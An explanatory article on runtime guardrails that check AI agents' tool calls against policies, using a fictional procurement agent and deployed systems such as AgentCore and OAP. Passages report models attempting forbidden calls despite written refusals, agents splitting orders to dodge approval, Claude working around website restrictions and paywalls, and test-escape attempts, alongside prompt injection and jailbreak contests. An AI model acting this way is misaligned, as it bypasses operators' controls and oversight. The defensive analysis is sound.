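# Runtime guardrails for AI agents: enforcing policy, contracts and risk limits during operation

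## What a runtime guardrail is

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools that read or change outside systems, for example to search a database, send an email or place an order. A runtime guardrail is a mechanism outside the model that decides, while the agent runs, whether to allow an action, block it, alter it, or hold it until a person has decided. Organisations use guardrails to keep agents within written policies, the terms of a task, and limits on money and risk. Operating systems and firewalls used the same idea long before language models, checking the steps of a running program against a set of rules and stopping the program when its next step would break one.

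### The agent loop

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent runs in a loop. The model receives the user's instruction and a record of what has happened so far, then proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with certain arguments, such as a payment with a recipient and an amount. The software around the model runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then proposes another call or ends the task. An episode is one complete run on a task, made up of many such actions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) cites ReAct, a method from 2022, for this pattern of interleaving a model's reasoning with its actions.

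*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines the loop formally. Given a user's instruction *u* and the agent's current state *sᵢ*, the model chooses an action *aᵢ* = Δ(*u*, *sᵢ*). The action produces an observation *ωᵢ*, from which the agent builds its next state, *sᵢ₊₁* = Π(*ωᵢ*). Repeating this gives a trajectory *s₀* → *s₁* → … → *sₙ*, with one action on each arrow. The agent affects the outside world only through *aᵢ*, so a guardrail can step in at that point. The loop also creates a danger, because an observation may be a web page or an email written by a stranger, and it feeds directly into the choice of the next action.

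A forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it executes, as *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) points out. Harmful text, by contrast, does damage only after someone reads it, and a filter can remove it or the reader can ignore it first. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives two examples of irreversible actions, a mistaken command that deletes files and a request that posts secrets to an attacker's server. Regenerating the model's output does not restore the files or make the secrets private again. Neither case requires a malicious user. Drawing on earlier surveys of agent failures, Yang holds that the most common incident is an accident in which an over-eager agent expands a harmless instruction into a destructive series of steps.

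### A procurement agent with five rules

A fictional example makes the rest easier to follow. A company runs an agent that compares quotes, places purchase orders and writes to suppliers. The company sets it five rules:

1. Buy only from approved vendors.
2. Get a person's approval for any order above €5,000.
3. Spend at most €20,000 per vendor per day.
4. Send no personal data to outsiders.
5. Use at most €5.00 of model time per task.

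The vendor list and the €5,000 threshold come from a case study in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026). The daily cap and the ban on sending personal data adapt two policies that *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) sets for an assistant with access to email and payments. The limit on model time applies to the agent's own consumption, since every call to a language model costs money whether or not the task succeeds.

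Suppose the agent has to replace some laptops and the best quote is €6,200. It proposes a call to create the purchase order. The vendor is on the approved list, but the amount is above €5,000, so the guardrail holds the order until a manager approves it. If the company has already spent €15,000 with that vendor on the same day, the order would bring the total to €21,200, which is over the daily cap, and the guardrail blocks it even with the manager's approval. To apply the cap, the guardrail has to keep a record of earlier orders, because the proposed call doesn't include them.

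The rules also have gaps that are not obvious from their wording. A guardrail that enforces them perfectly would still let four orders of exactly €5,000 each use up a vendor's daily cap without human approval, because none of the orders is above the threshold.

A program can look up vendor numbers and add amounts, but checking whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning. Ray leaves that check to a judge, which is a model or classifier that estimates whether an action breaks a policy, and it can be wrong.

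### What the definition includes

Koch restricts the term "runtime guardrail" to mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape actions during execution. This excludes governance documents, organisational processes and audits after the event. Escalating an action here means holding it until a person or a higher authority decides on it. The policy is the set of rules stating which actions are permitted, forbidden or conditional. The gate is the component that returns the decision before an action takes effect.

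Ray defines a gate as a computable function that takes the history of actions that have taken effect, the agent's proposed action, and the scores from any judges. It returns *allow*, *block* or *substitute*. Blocking replaces the proposed action with a "no-op", which has no external effect, while substituting replaces it with a different action. Working systems use different sets of responses. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, a specification for agent software, requires all governed actions to pass through a single engine, which returns structured allow or deny decisions. Rules written in the AgentSpec language can stop the agent, ask the user to inspect the action, call another action, or tell a language model to re-examine the plan. The last response is a borderline case under the definition, because the rule runs outside the model but what happens next depends on a language model's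 output.

A guardrail sits outside the agent's model but can use a language model of its own. Google offers one such check, in preview as of November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview*, a policy engine examines each proposed tool call against the user's prompt, the conversation history and the operator's policies. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when a call fails the check, the engine replaces the model's whole response with a denial message and the call does not run. The check counts as a guardrail because the agent's own model takes no part in the decision.

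### Instructions, training, filters and alerts

The company could write its five rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This would help, but the model might still break the rules. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in scenarios that invited them to misuse sensitive data, many using "jailbreak" wording meant to get round a model's safeguards. Under a neutral prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool calls in 31% of runs. That figure rose to 73% when an added paragraph told the model to verify that each action was authorised, and fell to 16% when a paragraph urged it to use its tools proactively. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 74% to 95% across the same prompts. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these percentages are out of date. The differences between prompts are more instructive,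 because they come from changing only a few sentences. An instruction is only part of the text a model receives, and other text can outweigh it. Pogorelec's examples are a user with a good reason and a document that contains its own instructions, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls the result "embedded" rails, in contrast to the "programmable" rails that an operator adds around a model and can change at any time. General training cannot supply the list of vendors that one company has approved this month. It also carries over poorly from what a model writes to what it does. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, GPT-5.2 under the tool-encouraging prompt refused in its written reply 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it attempted the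 forbidden call. The corresponding share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%, but much of that model's advantage came from calling no tools at all. In neutral-prompt runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided violations only 11% to 24% of the time. The scoring was strict, since any call to a data tool counted as a violation in four of the six domains, whatever its arguments. Even so, a developer who tested only what the model wrote would have recorded most of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals as successes.

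A text filter checks what goes into a model or what comes out of it. Llama Guard, released by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023), is a language model fine-tuned to label a user's message or a model's response as safe or unsafe and to name the category of harm, such as violence or criminal planning. An order for €50,000 of office chairs from an unapproved vendor fits no such category. Yang similarly objects that a filter's label for a command that deletes a file system depends on the surrounding text, when what matters is that nobody can undo the deletion. The distinction between a text filter and a guardrail can blur, because a classifier can also take the arguments of a proposed tool call as its input. If its output can stop the call, the classifier serves as the judge in a guardrail.

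An alert detects the same violations but doesn't stop them. *Mind the GAP* compares the two approaches by running its rules in two modes. "Observe" logged each violation and let the call proceed, while "Enforce" blocked the call and removed personal data from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced the share of runs that combined a forbidden call with personal data in the model's reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about ten points. The benefit came from stopping actions, and these runs show no sign that the models learned to behave better.

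Many products offer both functions and let the customer choose between them with a setting. Revenium sells tools for tracking companies' AI spending. In *Revenium launches Guardrails to block rogue AI calls*, Mitchell (2026) describes its rules, which customers can set either to send an alert or to block a call before it reaches the model's provider. Google advises customers to review its judge's verdicts in a "dry run" before enforcing them, since a language model's verdicts may vary. AgentTrust, Yang's own system, gives each proposed action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. An action that receives a warning still executes, so the warning informs the company of a violation but doesn't prevent it.

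Unlike an attestation, a guardrail checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. An attestation is a statement by a responsible party or an auditor, for instance under an audit standard, that controls existed or worked on a certain date or over a period.

### From execution monitors to agent guardrails

The basic design comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps as it runs and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. He called this "execution monitoring" and included firewalls and most operating-system protections in the category. For example, a policy might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program reads a file, and then terminates the program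 if it tries to send a message. The company's daily spending cap works the same way, but its monitor keeps a running total per vendor instead of the two states. Schneider also worked out which policies such monitors can enforce.

Two years later, *More Enforceable Security Policies* described monitors that can suppress a single action, or insert others, without terminating the program. Most agent guardrails work this way. For example, an agent whose purchase order is refused can look for another vendor.

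Researchers in robotics and machine learning applied the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a "shield" that either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects the learner's chosen action only when it is unsafe. A designer computes the shield in advance from a formal specification and a coarse model of the environment. The model makes it possible to block actions that would lead to unavoidable danger later. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which braking would come too late. Ray classes a shield as a gate and notes that its designers could assume a condition that a program can check exactly and a model of the environment that is usually finite. Neither assumption holds for an agent that writes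 emails and pays invoices, because its actions contain arbitrary text and amounts, and some of the conditions need a judge to evaluate them.

As chatbots spread, people began using the word "guardrail" for controls on text. Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA built a program that sits between the user and the model and steers the conversation with rules the developer writes. In a test with gpt-3.5-turbo, their input and output checks blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the model alone. The checks also blocked about 2% of helpful requests. Llama Guard followed two months later, in December 2023. This work mainly controlled what a model writes, although the NVIDIA toolkit could already call a developer's own code during a conversation.

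Checks on agents' actions have been a field of their own since 2025. AgentSpec, which appeared in March of that year, describes itself as the first framework to enforce customisable safety rules on language-model agents at runtime. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm, in case the agent has picked the wrong Bob. In their tests, such rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, and added only milliseconds of delay. Other groups have since compiled company policies into executable checks, derived rules from policy documents, or trained models to assess each proposed call.

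In November 2026, *LEANGUARD* (2026) reported a stricter variant, with policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In customer-service tasks with five small and mid-sized models, agents without the guardrail executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it executed none. The zero follows from the design, because the system refuses every call the written policy forbids, and it does not show whether the policy forbids the right calls. Task success did not change significantly when blocked agents also received the broken rule and a hint. On a separate benchmark, direct prompt injections succeeded in 57.9% of cases without the guardrail and 5.9% with it.

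## How an action is intercepted and decided

A tool call has no effect until the software around the model runs it. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an AWS post, therefore places the check between the model's proposed call and the tool. It recommends treating the model as untrusted, because nobody can predict its decisions, and keeping the check outside both the agent's code and the tools.

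### One purchase order, step by step

Suppose that at 14:05 the procurement agent proposes a €6,200 order for laptops from an approved vendor, with which the company has already spent €9,000 that day. The program that runs the agent reaches a "hook", where it must call the gate and wait for a decision before running the tool. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes such a hook for the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for authorising tool calls. A malicious web page may cause the model to request a payment, but the request must still pass the gate because the hook is part of the surrounding program.

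The call alone contains too little information for a decision. The gate has to add facts from systems that the model cannot alter:

| Fact | Value | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and vendor | Create order, laptop vendor | The model's call |
| Amount | €6,200 | The model's call, compared with the stored quote |
| Identity | Procurement agent | A signed credential |
| Time | 14:05 | The gate's own clock |
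| Vendor status | Approved | The company's vendor list |
| Spent with this vendor today | €9,000 | The purchasing ledger |

AWS makes the same separation in a sample rule for bulk discounts. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot invent or change, while the order quantity comes from the model's call. The rule can reject a quantity outside the permitted range, but it cannot check whether the customer asked for 60 items or the model made the number up. The table compares the amount with the stored quote for the same reason. If the model wrote €620 by mistake, a gate that relied on the call alone would let the order through without approval.

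*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the model issues an "intent", a structured proposal with a written justification, and a separate control plane checks it against the true state of the system. In the paper's example, an agent orders the shutdown of a critical database server because it has misunderstood which part of the system it is dealing with. The command is well formed, so the mistake can only be found by checking the command against the real system.

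Once the gate has assembled the facts, it looks up the policy. OAP's published algorithm runs its tests in a fixed order. It first confirms that the agent's credential, the "passport", is active and that the capabilities it grants include the requested tool. It then finds the rules for that tool and denies the call if there are none. Next it checks that the identity behind the agent has been verified at least as thoroughly as the rules require. After that it evaluates the rules one by one and denies the call if any forbidden condition is met. If the call passes all these tests, the algorithm finally determines whether a person must approve it.

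The laptop vendor is approved, and the order would bring the day's total to €15,200, under the €20,000 cap. Because the order is above €5,000, the gate holds it and notifies a manager. Putting the approval test last means the manager doesn't have to review orders that the cap would block.

If the manager approves the order at 16:00, the facts from 14:05 may be out of date. If a second order for €5,000 had gone to the same vendor in the meantime, the laptops would bring the total to €20,200, which is over the cap. A well-designed gate therefore checks the order again after approval and before execution. If the order still passes, the purchasing system creates it, the ledger adds €6,200 to the vendor's total, and the agent receives the result as its next observation.

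He and Yu write the link between decision and execution as a formula. Let *i* be the intent, *s* the true state of the system and *P* the set of policies. An evaluation function *E* returns 1 or 0, and the execution operator *X* follows it:

*X*(*i*, *s*, *P*) = *a* if *E*(*i*, *s*, *P*) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise.

Here *a* is the concrete action and ⊥ means nothing runs. *E* returns 1 only when two separate checks succeed. The first compares the intent with the policies and the true state, and the second tests whether the intent fits the model's own justification and the information it had. In a prototype for managing cloud servers, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe intents and the consistency check rejected the other 7%. He and Yu state that the guarantee assumes every change to the system goes through *X*.

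The sequence ends with a log entry. OAP signs an entry for each decision, including refusals, that records the agent, the tool, its parameters, the outcome and the time.

### Allow, block, rewrite, delay or escalate

Allowing a call passes it to the tool unchanged, and blocking prevents it from reaching the tool. The other three responses are more complicated because the agent gets something different from what it asked for, or gets it later.

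Some gates rewrite a call before it executes. A rewrite may narrow only the access a call carries and leave the rest of the request unchanged. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a gateway that replaces the agent's access token with credentials limited to a single client organisation's data. The gateway makes this change before it evaluates the policy, so it checks the same request that the tool receives.

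Changing the substance of a call is riskier than removing a phone number from an outgoing email, which is usually harmless. A gate could cut an order from ten laptops to eight to keep it under the cap, but the user may have ten new employees, and an agent that isn't told about the change will report that ten laptops are on their way. Whenever the gate alters a call, it should return the altered call to the agent along with the result, or the agent will plan its next steps from a false record.

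A delay makes the call wait for a time or a condition, with no person involved. For example, an order that would exceed today's cap could go out tomorrow morning if the quote is still valid. Delays also suit rate limits. OAP's sample passport allows 60 calls a minute, but the specification's only decisions are allow, deny and escalate, so the surrounding software would have to handle any waiting and retrying.

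The AWS post describes escalation to a person as a safety net for critical operations, but warns that people who must approve too many actions grow tired of checking them. Escalation also takes more engineering than the other responses because the system must store the pending call, reach the right person and resume the task hours later. Uchibeke's paper specifies escalation, but the reference implementation did not include it as of March 2026, so companies that needed human approval had to build it into their own applications.

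### What a gate can see from each position

A company can put the gate in a gateway, which is a server on the network between the agent and its tools. It can also put the gate inside the agent software, the program that calls the model and runs the tools, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare the information available at each position. Applied to the laptop order, their comparison looks like this:

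| Position | What it sees of the order | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The full request: tool, vendor, amount and transmitted metadata | The agent's session, unless the request includes it |
| Agent software | The tool, its arguments and the session so far | Anything that happens outside its own dispatch of tools |
| Operating system | A process opening a connection to the purchasing system's address | The tool, the session and the contents of the request |

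The gateway or the agent software must therefore enforce the €5,000 threshold, because the kernel records which process opened which file or network address, but not amounts in euros. Its records also include processes unrelated to the agent, which makes them harder to interpret. However, the operating system is well placed to enforce a rule such as "this agent may not open the payroll files", whatever program the agent uses to try.

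A control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. Toyoda and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the decision records of real products with what the kernel had observed. They note that they did not assess the quality of the policies, so a checked action may still have been judged incorrectly. Gateways form the largest group among the products they classified, probably because one gateway can serve many agents at once and needs no changes to the machines they run on.

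Uchibeke uses two examples to argue for combining positions. In the first, an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction requests a $500 charge. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment that restricts an agent's files and network connections, lets the charge through because the payment service is a permitted address. A policy gate compares the two amounts and denies the charge. In the second, an injected instruction makes the agent try to read a system file. The gate denies the request because the passport doesn't cover such files, and the sandbox would block access even if the gate missed it. According to *APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up to Uchibeke's paper, a gate prevents an action, while a sandbox limits the damage from an action that has already run.

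### Deployed systems

Amazon intercepts tool calls at a gateway in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature on 3 March. Security and compliance staff write the rules in a policy language called Cedar, or in plain English that the service converts to Cedar, and can change them without touching the agent's code. Once a customer attaches a policy engine to a gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule similar to the purchasing example, which permits a refund only when the user is "John" and the amount is under $500. The user's name comes from the login token and the amount from the model's call.

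Two kinds of rules, *permit* and *forbid*, decide each call, and *forbid* always overrides *permit*. The order in which the engine reads the rules therefore doesn't affect the outcome, but the outcome can be surprising. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund to a gold customer. AWS automatically checks for such conflicts when an AWS customer attaches the policies.

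Cedar has no stateful operations, so a rule can compare a day's spending with a cap but cannot keep a running total between calls. The procurement company would have to supply the total from outside. In AgentCore, it could do this with an "interceptor", the customer's own code that runs before the policy and can add facts to the request. The first version of OAP had a similar gap because it evaluated each call independently. A draft of the next version keeps totals for each agent, so it can catch a series of small transfers that together exceed a limit.

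The AgentCore gateway can enforce policy before the agent proposes an action. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway omits any that the current rules would deny in every case. The model therefore doesn't see those tools or waste steps on calls that would be denied.

Customers can also base the decision partly on a classifier's score. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's walk-through, sets up a rule against violent content. The policy engine calls a separate classifier and compares the confidence score it returns with a threshold written into the rule. This comparison is exact, but the classifier's score may be wrong.

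AgentCore also has a mode that only logs decisions, similar to Google's dry run. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing policies in that mode first, because a badly written rule can stop legitimate work as soon as it goes live.

Microsoft's Foundry, a service for building and hosting agents, applies guardrails when the agent makes a tool call and again when the tool responds, according to Toyoda and colleagues. The second check controls what the model reads next, for instance by removing an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a supplier's web page, but it comes too late to stop a purchase order.

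OAP places its gate in the agent software, through hooks that products such as Claude Code and Cursor already provide. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops OAP, reports a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, the policy permitted almost anything, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model itself refused to request a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, despite a $5,000 prize. Several participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the gate denied the call.

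The contest is good evidence that talking to the model does not get a call past the gate. It is weaker evidence about the policy, because the agent had no capabilities and a $0 limit at the hardest level. The gate denied every request that reached it, as a disconnected payment system would have. A harder trial would give the agent real payments to make and count how many the gate blocked by mistake.

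### Measured delay

Every call has to wait for the gate to decide. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for OAP's cloud service over 1,000 requests, with 99% of requests finishing within 77 milliseconds. Of the 53 milliseconds, evaluating the policy takes about 15, looking up the passport about 20, signing the decision 10, and handling the web request the remaining 8. The service writes the log entry after returning its answer, so logging adds no delay.

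The 53-millisecond figure covers processing on the server but excludes network time, so an agent would wait longer in practice. Running the check on the agent's own machine avoids the network but was slower in the same tests, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because the software started a separate Python process for each decision. A program that stayed in memory could avoid that delay.

Other measurements are lower. He and Yu report a median added delay of 12.4 milliseconds in their prototype. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports an average of about 0.016 milliseconds for a single policy operation in a computer's memory, but warns that this isn't the full overhead of adding authorisation to a system. The figures come from different machines and cover different steps, so they can't be used to rank the products. Still, applying a rule seems to take almost no time, and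 most of the delay seems to come from fetching facts, signing records and sending messages.

According to Uchibeke, a typical tool takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run. An agent that makes 40 calls in an episode would spend about two seconds waiting for a 53-millisecond gate, which few users would notice. A judge adds more, since Uchibeke estimates 50 to 200 milliseconds for each screening call to a small model. Human approval is several orders of magnitude slower, so a company that wants fast agents will gain more from escalating less often than from speeding up the rule engine.

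### When the check cannot be completed

A gate may be unable to check an action because the purchasing ledger is offline, the judge times out, or the call lacks a field that a rule needs. A fail-closed gate then blocks the action, and a fail-open gate lets it proceed. With the ledger offline, a fail-closed gate would hold up the laptop order even though it is well within the cap. A fail-open gate would let the agent place any number of orders until the ledger came back.

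OAP fails closed by default. It denies a call if the authorisation service is unreachable, the passport has expired or no policy exists for the tool. Operators can switch to fail-open during development or migration, and the log records the override. The default matters because anyone who could cause an error in a fail-open gate could bypass the check. In the contest, 173 of the gate's denials, about 7%, were for malformed or incomplete requests, and 150 of those came at the hardest level. Uchibeke thinks participants sent broken requests on purpose.

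Failing closed can also cause harm, because blocking an action is sometimes worse than allowing it. Suppose the agent accidentally places the same order twice, and the gate goes offline before the agent can cancel the duplicate. A fail-closed gate blocks the cancellation, and the company pays for two sets of laptops. One remedy is to set the failure behaviour separately for each type of action, so that payments are blocked while searches for quotes and cancellations of recent orders can proceed. Escalations also need a rule for when nobody responds. If the manager is on holiday, the gate must refuse the order after a set time or pass it to a deputy. Otherwise, the task will wait indefinitely.

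### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal goes back to the model as an observation, and the loop continues. OAP returns a reason code, such as one for an exceeded limit or a forbidden recipient, and a plain-language explanation. The agent can pass this on to the user or look for a permitted way to finish the task.

The same explanation can help an agent evade the rule. An agent that learns its €6,200 laptop order needs approval because it is above €5,000 might wait for the manager, or it might split the order into two of €3,100. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because splitting the order is the quickest way to get the laptops. Outsiders can also exploit refusals. Toyoda and colleagues cite an attack that extracts confidential information from the pattern of what a system denies.

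Agents do behave this way in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites and servers. In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One group of cases involved data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

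A refusal therefore has to cover the result as well as the particular call. If the approval rule adds up all orders to one vendor for the same goods, the agent can't avoid the rule by splitting an order. The gate can also count refusals within an episode and end the task after a certain number, although a low limit would cut off agents that are trying to comply.

Anthropic has adopted the stricter response for its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. But those cases were already known, and the company has switched off live internet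 access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tooling reliably catches such behaviour.

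## Which requirements can be checked at runtime

A gate can apply a rule only after someone has expressed it in terms of actions and facts. The procurement company's vendor list and spending limits are almost in that form already. Many other requirements come from laws, international standards and internal policies, which are written for managers and lawyers. Someone has to decide which of these requirements a gate can check, and then translate those.

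### Why a gate cannot load a standard

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Both cover AI in general, and Koch points out that neither defines a policy language, a format for actions or a model of how a system executes. One objective Koch draws from such standards is "ensure access is authorized and auditable", which doesn't specify a tool or a user, or define what counts as authorised.

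Even the more technical clauses let organisations choose their own measures. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to define and document their measures for verifying a system but prescribes none. The word "controls" can also mislead. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, notes that ISO and NIST use it for organisational policies and procedures as well as technical mechanisms. Koch warns that a company could therefore satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls.

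### Koch's translation method

Koch's paper, from April 2026, proposes five steps for getting from a standard to a working control. The first is to extract the objective, for example that large purchases need proper authorisation. The second is to rewrite it as a "control tuple" with seven parts:

*κ* = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩

The table fills in the tuple for two of the company's rules. The vendor column follows Koch's own example.

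| Part | Approved vendors | Orders above €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: who acts | Procurement agent | Procurement agent |
| *x*: type of action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| *r*: resource or outside effect | Vendor record | Company funds |
| *φ*: condition | Vendor is on the approved list | Amount is above €5,000 and no manager has approved it |
| *δ*: decision | Allow or deny | Escalate |
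| *ε*: evidence | Signed record of the decision | Approval token, requester's identity, time |
| *o*: accountable owner | Procurement department | Procurement department |

Filling in the table reveals details missing from the original sentence, such as whether the €5,000 includes tax and whether managers may approve their own requests. The tuple has no element for what happens when the check cannot be completed. *AI-GRACE* also calls for specifying this, the control's location, and the systems the control depends on.

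The third step is to rate how well the requirement suits enforcement at runtime. Koch's rubric has six criteria, and a requirement rates highly when:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action executes;
- a machine can observe the relevant state and context in advance;
- the policy can take the form of a crisp rule;
- applying the rule takes little social or ethical judgement;
- a mistake would be hard to undo;
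- the system can log the outcome and attribute it clearly.

Koch gives no numerical scale or weights, so a requirement's rating, such as "high" or "low", depends on the assessor. The criteria also mix two questions. Observability, crispness and judgement determine whether a gate can check the requirement, while timing and reversibility determine whether checking in advance is worthwhile. A gate could easily check every order for pens, but a company that can cancel such orders might prefer to review them monthly.

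The fourth step is to assign the requirement to one or more of four layers. The governance layer contains the objective, its thresholds and its exceptions. The design-time layer contains decisions made before the agent runs, such as which tools and credentials it receives. The runtime layer contains the gate, and the assurance layer contains audits, monitoring and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. The approved-vendor rule belongs in two layers because the list is much easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials. The fifth step is to name the evidence and the owner, since a rule with neither is hard to audit.

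Koch's method is a proposal that has not been tested empirically. Koch describes the paper as "position-plus-method" and relies on public summaries of the ISO standards, not their full text. *AI-GRACE*, from September 2026, offers another framework and does not test Koch's. Other researchers have since measured how well policy documents translate into checks. Those measurements help assess whether a rule keeps its meaning, but not whether Koch's rubric puts requirements in the right layer.

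### A four-part placement test

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reduce the choice of layer to four questions about a requirement *r*:

- **Observability, *O*:** Can the system observe the event before or at the moment of action?
- **Decidability, *D*:** Is the rule clear enough to automate without unacceptable ambiguity?
- **Timeliness, *T*:** Can the system intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
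- **Attestability, *A*:** If enforcement is imperfect, can someone still reconstruct the evidence from logs, signatures or similar records?

Each answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and two logical rules follow:

runtime candidate(*r*) ⇐ *O*(*r*) ∧ *D*(*r*) ∧ *T*(*r*)

assurance-first(*r*) ⇐ *A*(*r*) ∧ ¬(*O*(*r*) ∧ *D*(*r*) ∧ *T*(*r*))

A requirement is a candidate for the gate if the first three answers are all yes. If any of them is no but the evidence survives, the requirement goes mainly to auditors, who examine the records afterwards. The first rule doesn't depend on attestability, because a gate can block an order whether or not it keeps good records. The formulas don't cover a requirement that fails any of the first three questions and leaves no evidence. Koch and Wellbrock assign such a requirement to design time if nobody can observe or reconstruct the event, and they leave contested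 or value-laden questions to human judgement.

They apply the test to a procurement agent. The last row of the table gives their placements, and the answers above it follow from the example company's situation.

| | Approved vendors only | Approval above €5,000 | Fair vendor ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable? | Yes, the order names the vendor | Yes, the order states the amount | Partly, since one ranking doesn't show a pattern |
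| Decidable? | Yes, by looking up the list | Yes, by comparing two numbers | No, people disagree about what is fair |
| Timely? | Yes, before the order goes out | Yes, if the order can wait for a manager | Often not, since a vendor complains afterwards |
| Attestable? | Yes, from the log | Yes, from the approval record | Partly, from stored rankings and reasons |
| Placement | Runtime | Runtime, with later assurance | Human judgement, with later audit |

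The requirement to rank vendors fairly fails mainly on decidability. One manager may think it fair to rank by price alone, while another wants to give small or local firms a chance, and a gate cannot settle the disagreement. A precise substitute, such as a rule that no vendor may win more than half of the month's orders, would block a vendor that was the cheapest every time and allow a ranking that put one firm last for no good reason. A better approach is to agree on the ranking criteria in advance, store the reasons for each ranking, and let people review complaints. The gate can still enforce precise parts of the process, such as obtaining three quotes before ordering.

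Koch and Wellbrock describe requirements like this as misplaced runtime rules rather than failed ones. Schneider showed that an execution monitor cannot enforce some policies, even when they are stated precisely.

The yes-or-no answers involve some judgement. The company's ban on sending personal data to outsiders needs a judge to read each email, and the test allows probabilistic automation if the ambiguity is acceptable. Two assessors who tolerate different error rates could therefore disagree about whether the ban is decidable. The test comes from a synthesis of 24 sources with no new experiments, and Koch and Wellbrock leave to future work whether different assessors reach the same placements.

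### How many requirements qualify

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to extract individual rules from governance documents. A model then labelled each rule "testable" if an objective pass-or-fail check could exist for it.

| Document | Rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 rules |
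| NIST AI RMF, selected parts | 117 | 43.6% | 7 rules |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 rules |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% | 31 rules |

"Testable" covers much more than a gate can enforce, because the evidence may be a log, a configuration file or an attestation. The last column counts the rules that someone could test by examining the system's inputs and outputs, which is closer to what a gate does. It may leave out some access rules that a gate could enforce. The health-privacy rule probably does best because it states who may disclose which data and for what purpose. The labels are rough. In a hand-labelled sample, the model's testability labels were right for 55% of the AI Act passages and 71% to 76% of the others.

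Most instructions written for coding agents concern file contents or the agent's actions. For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for these agents. Of these policies, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain each change. Checking the others required inspecting file contents (38%), observing a single event such as a command (29%), or observing several events, such as running the tests before saving a change (16%).

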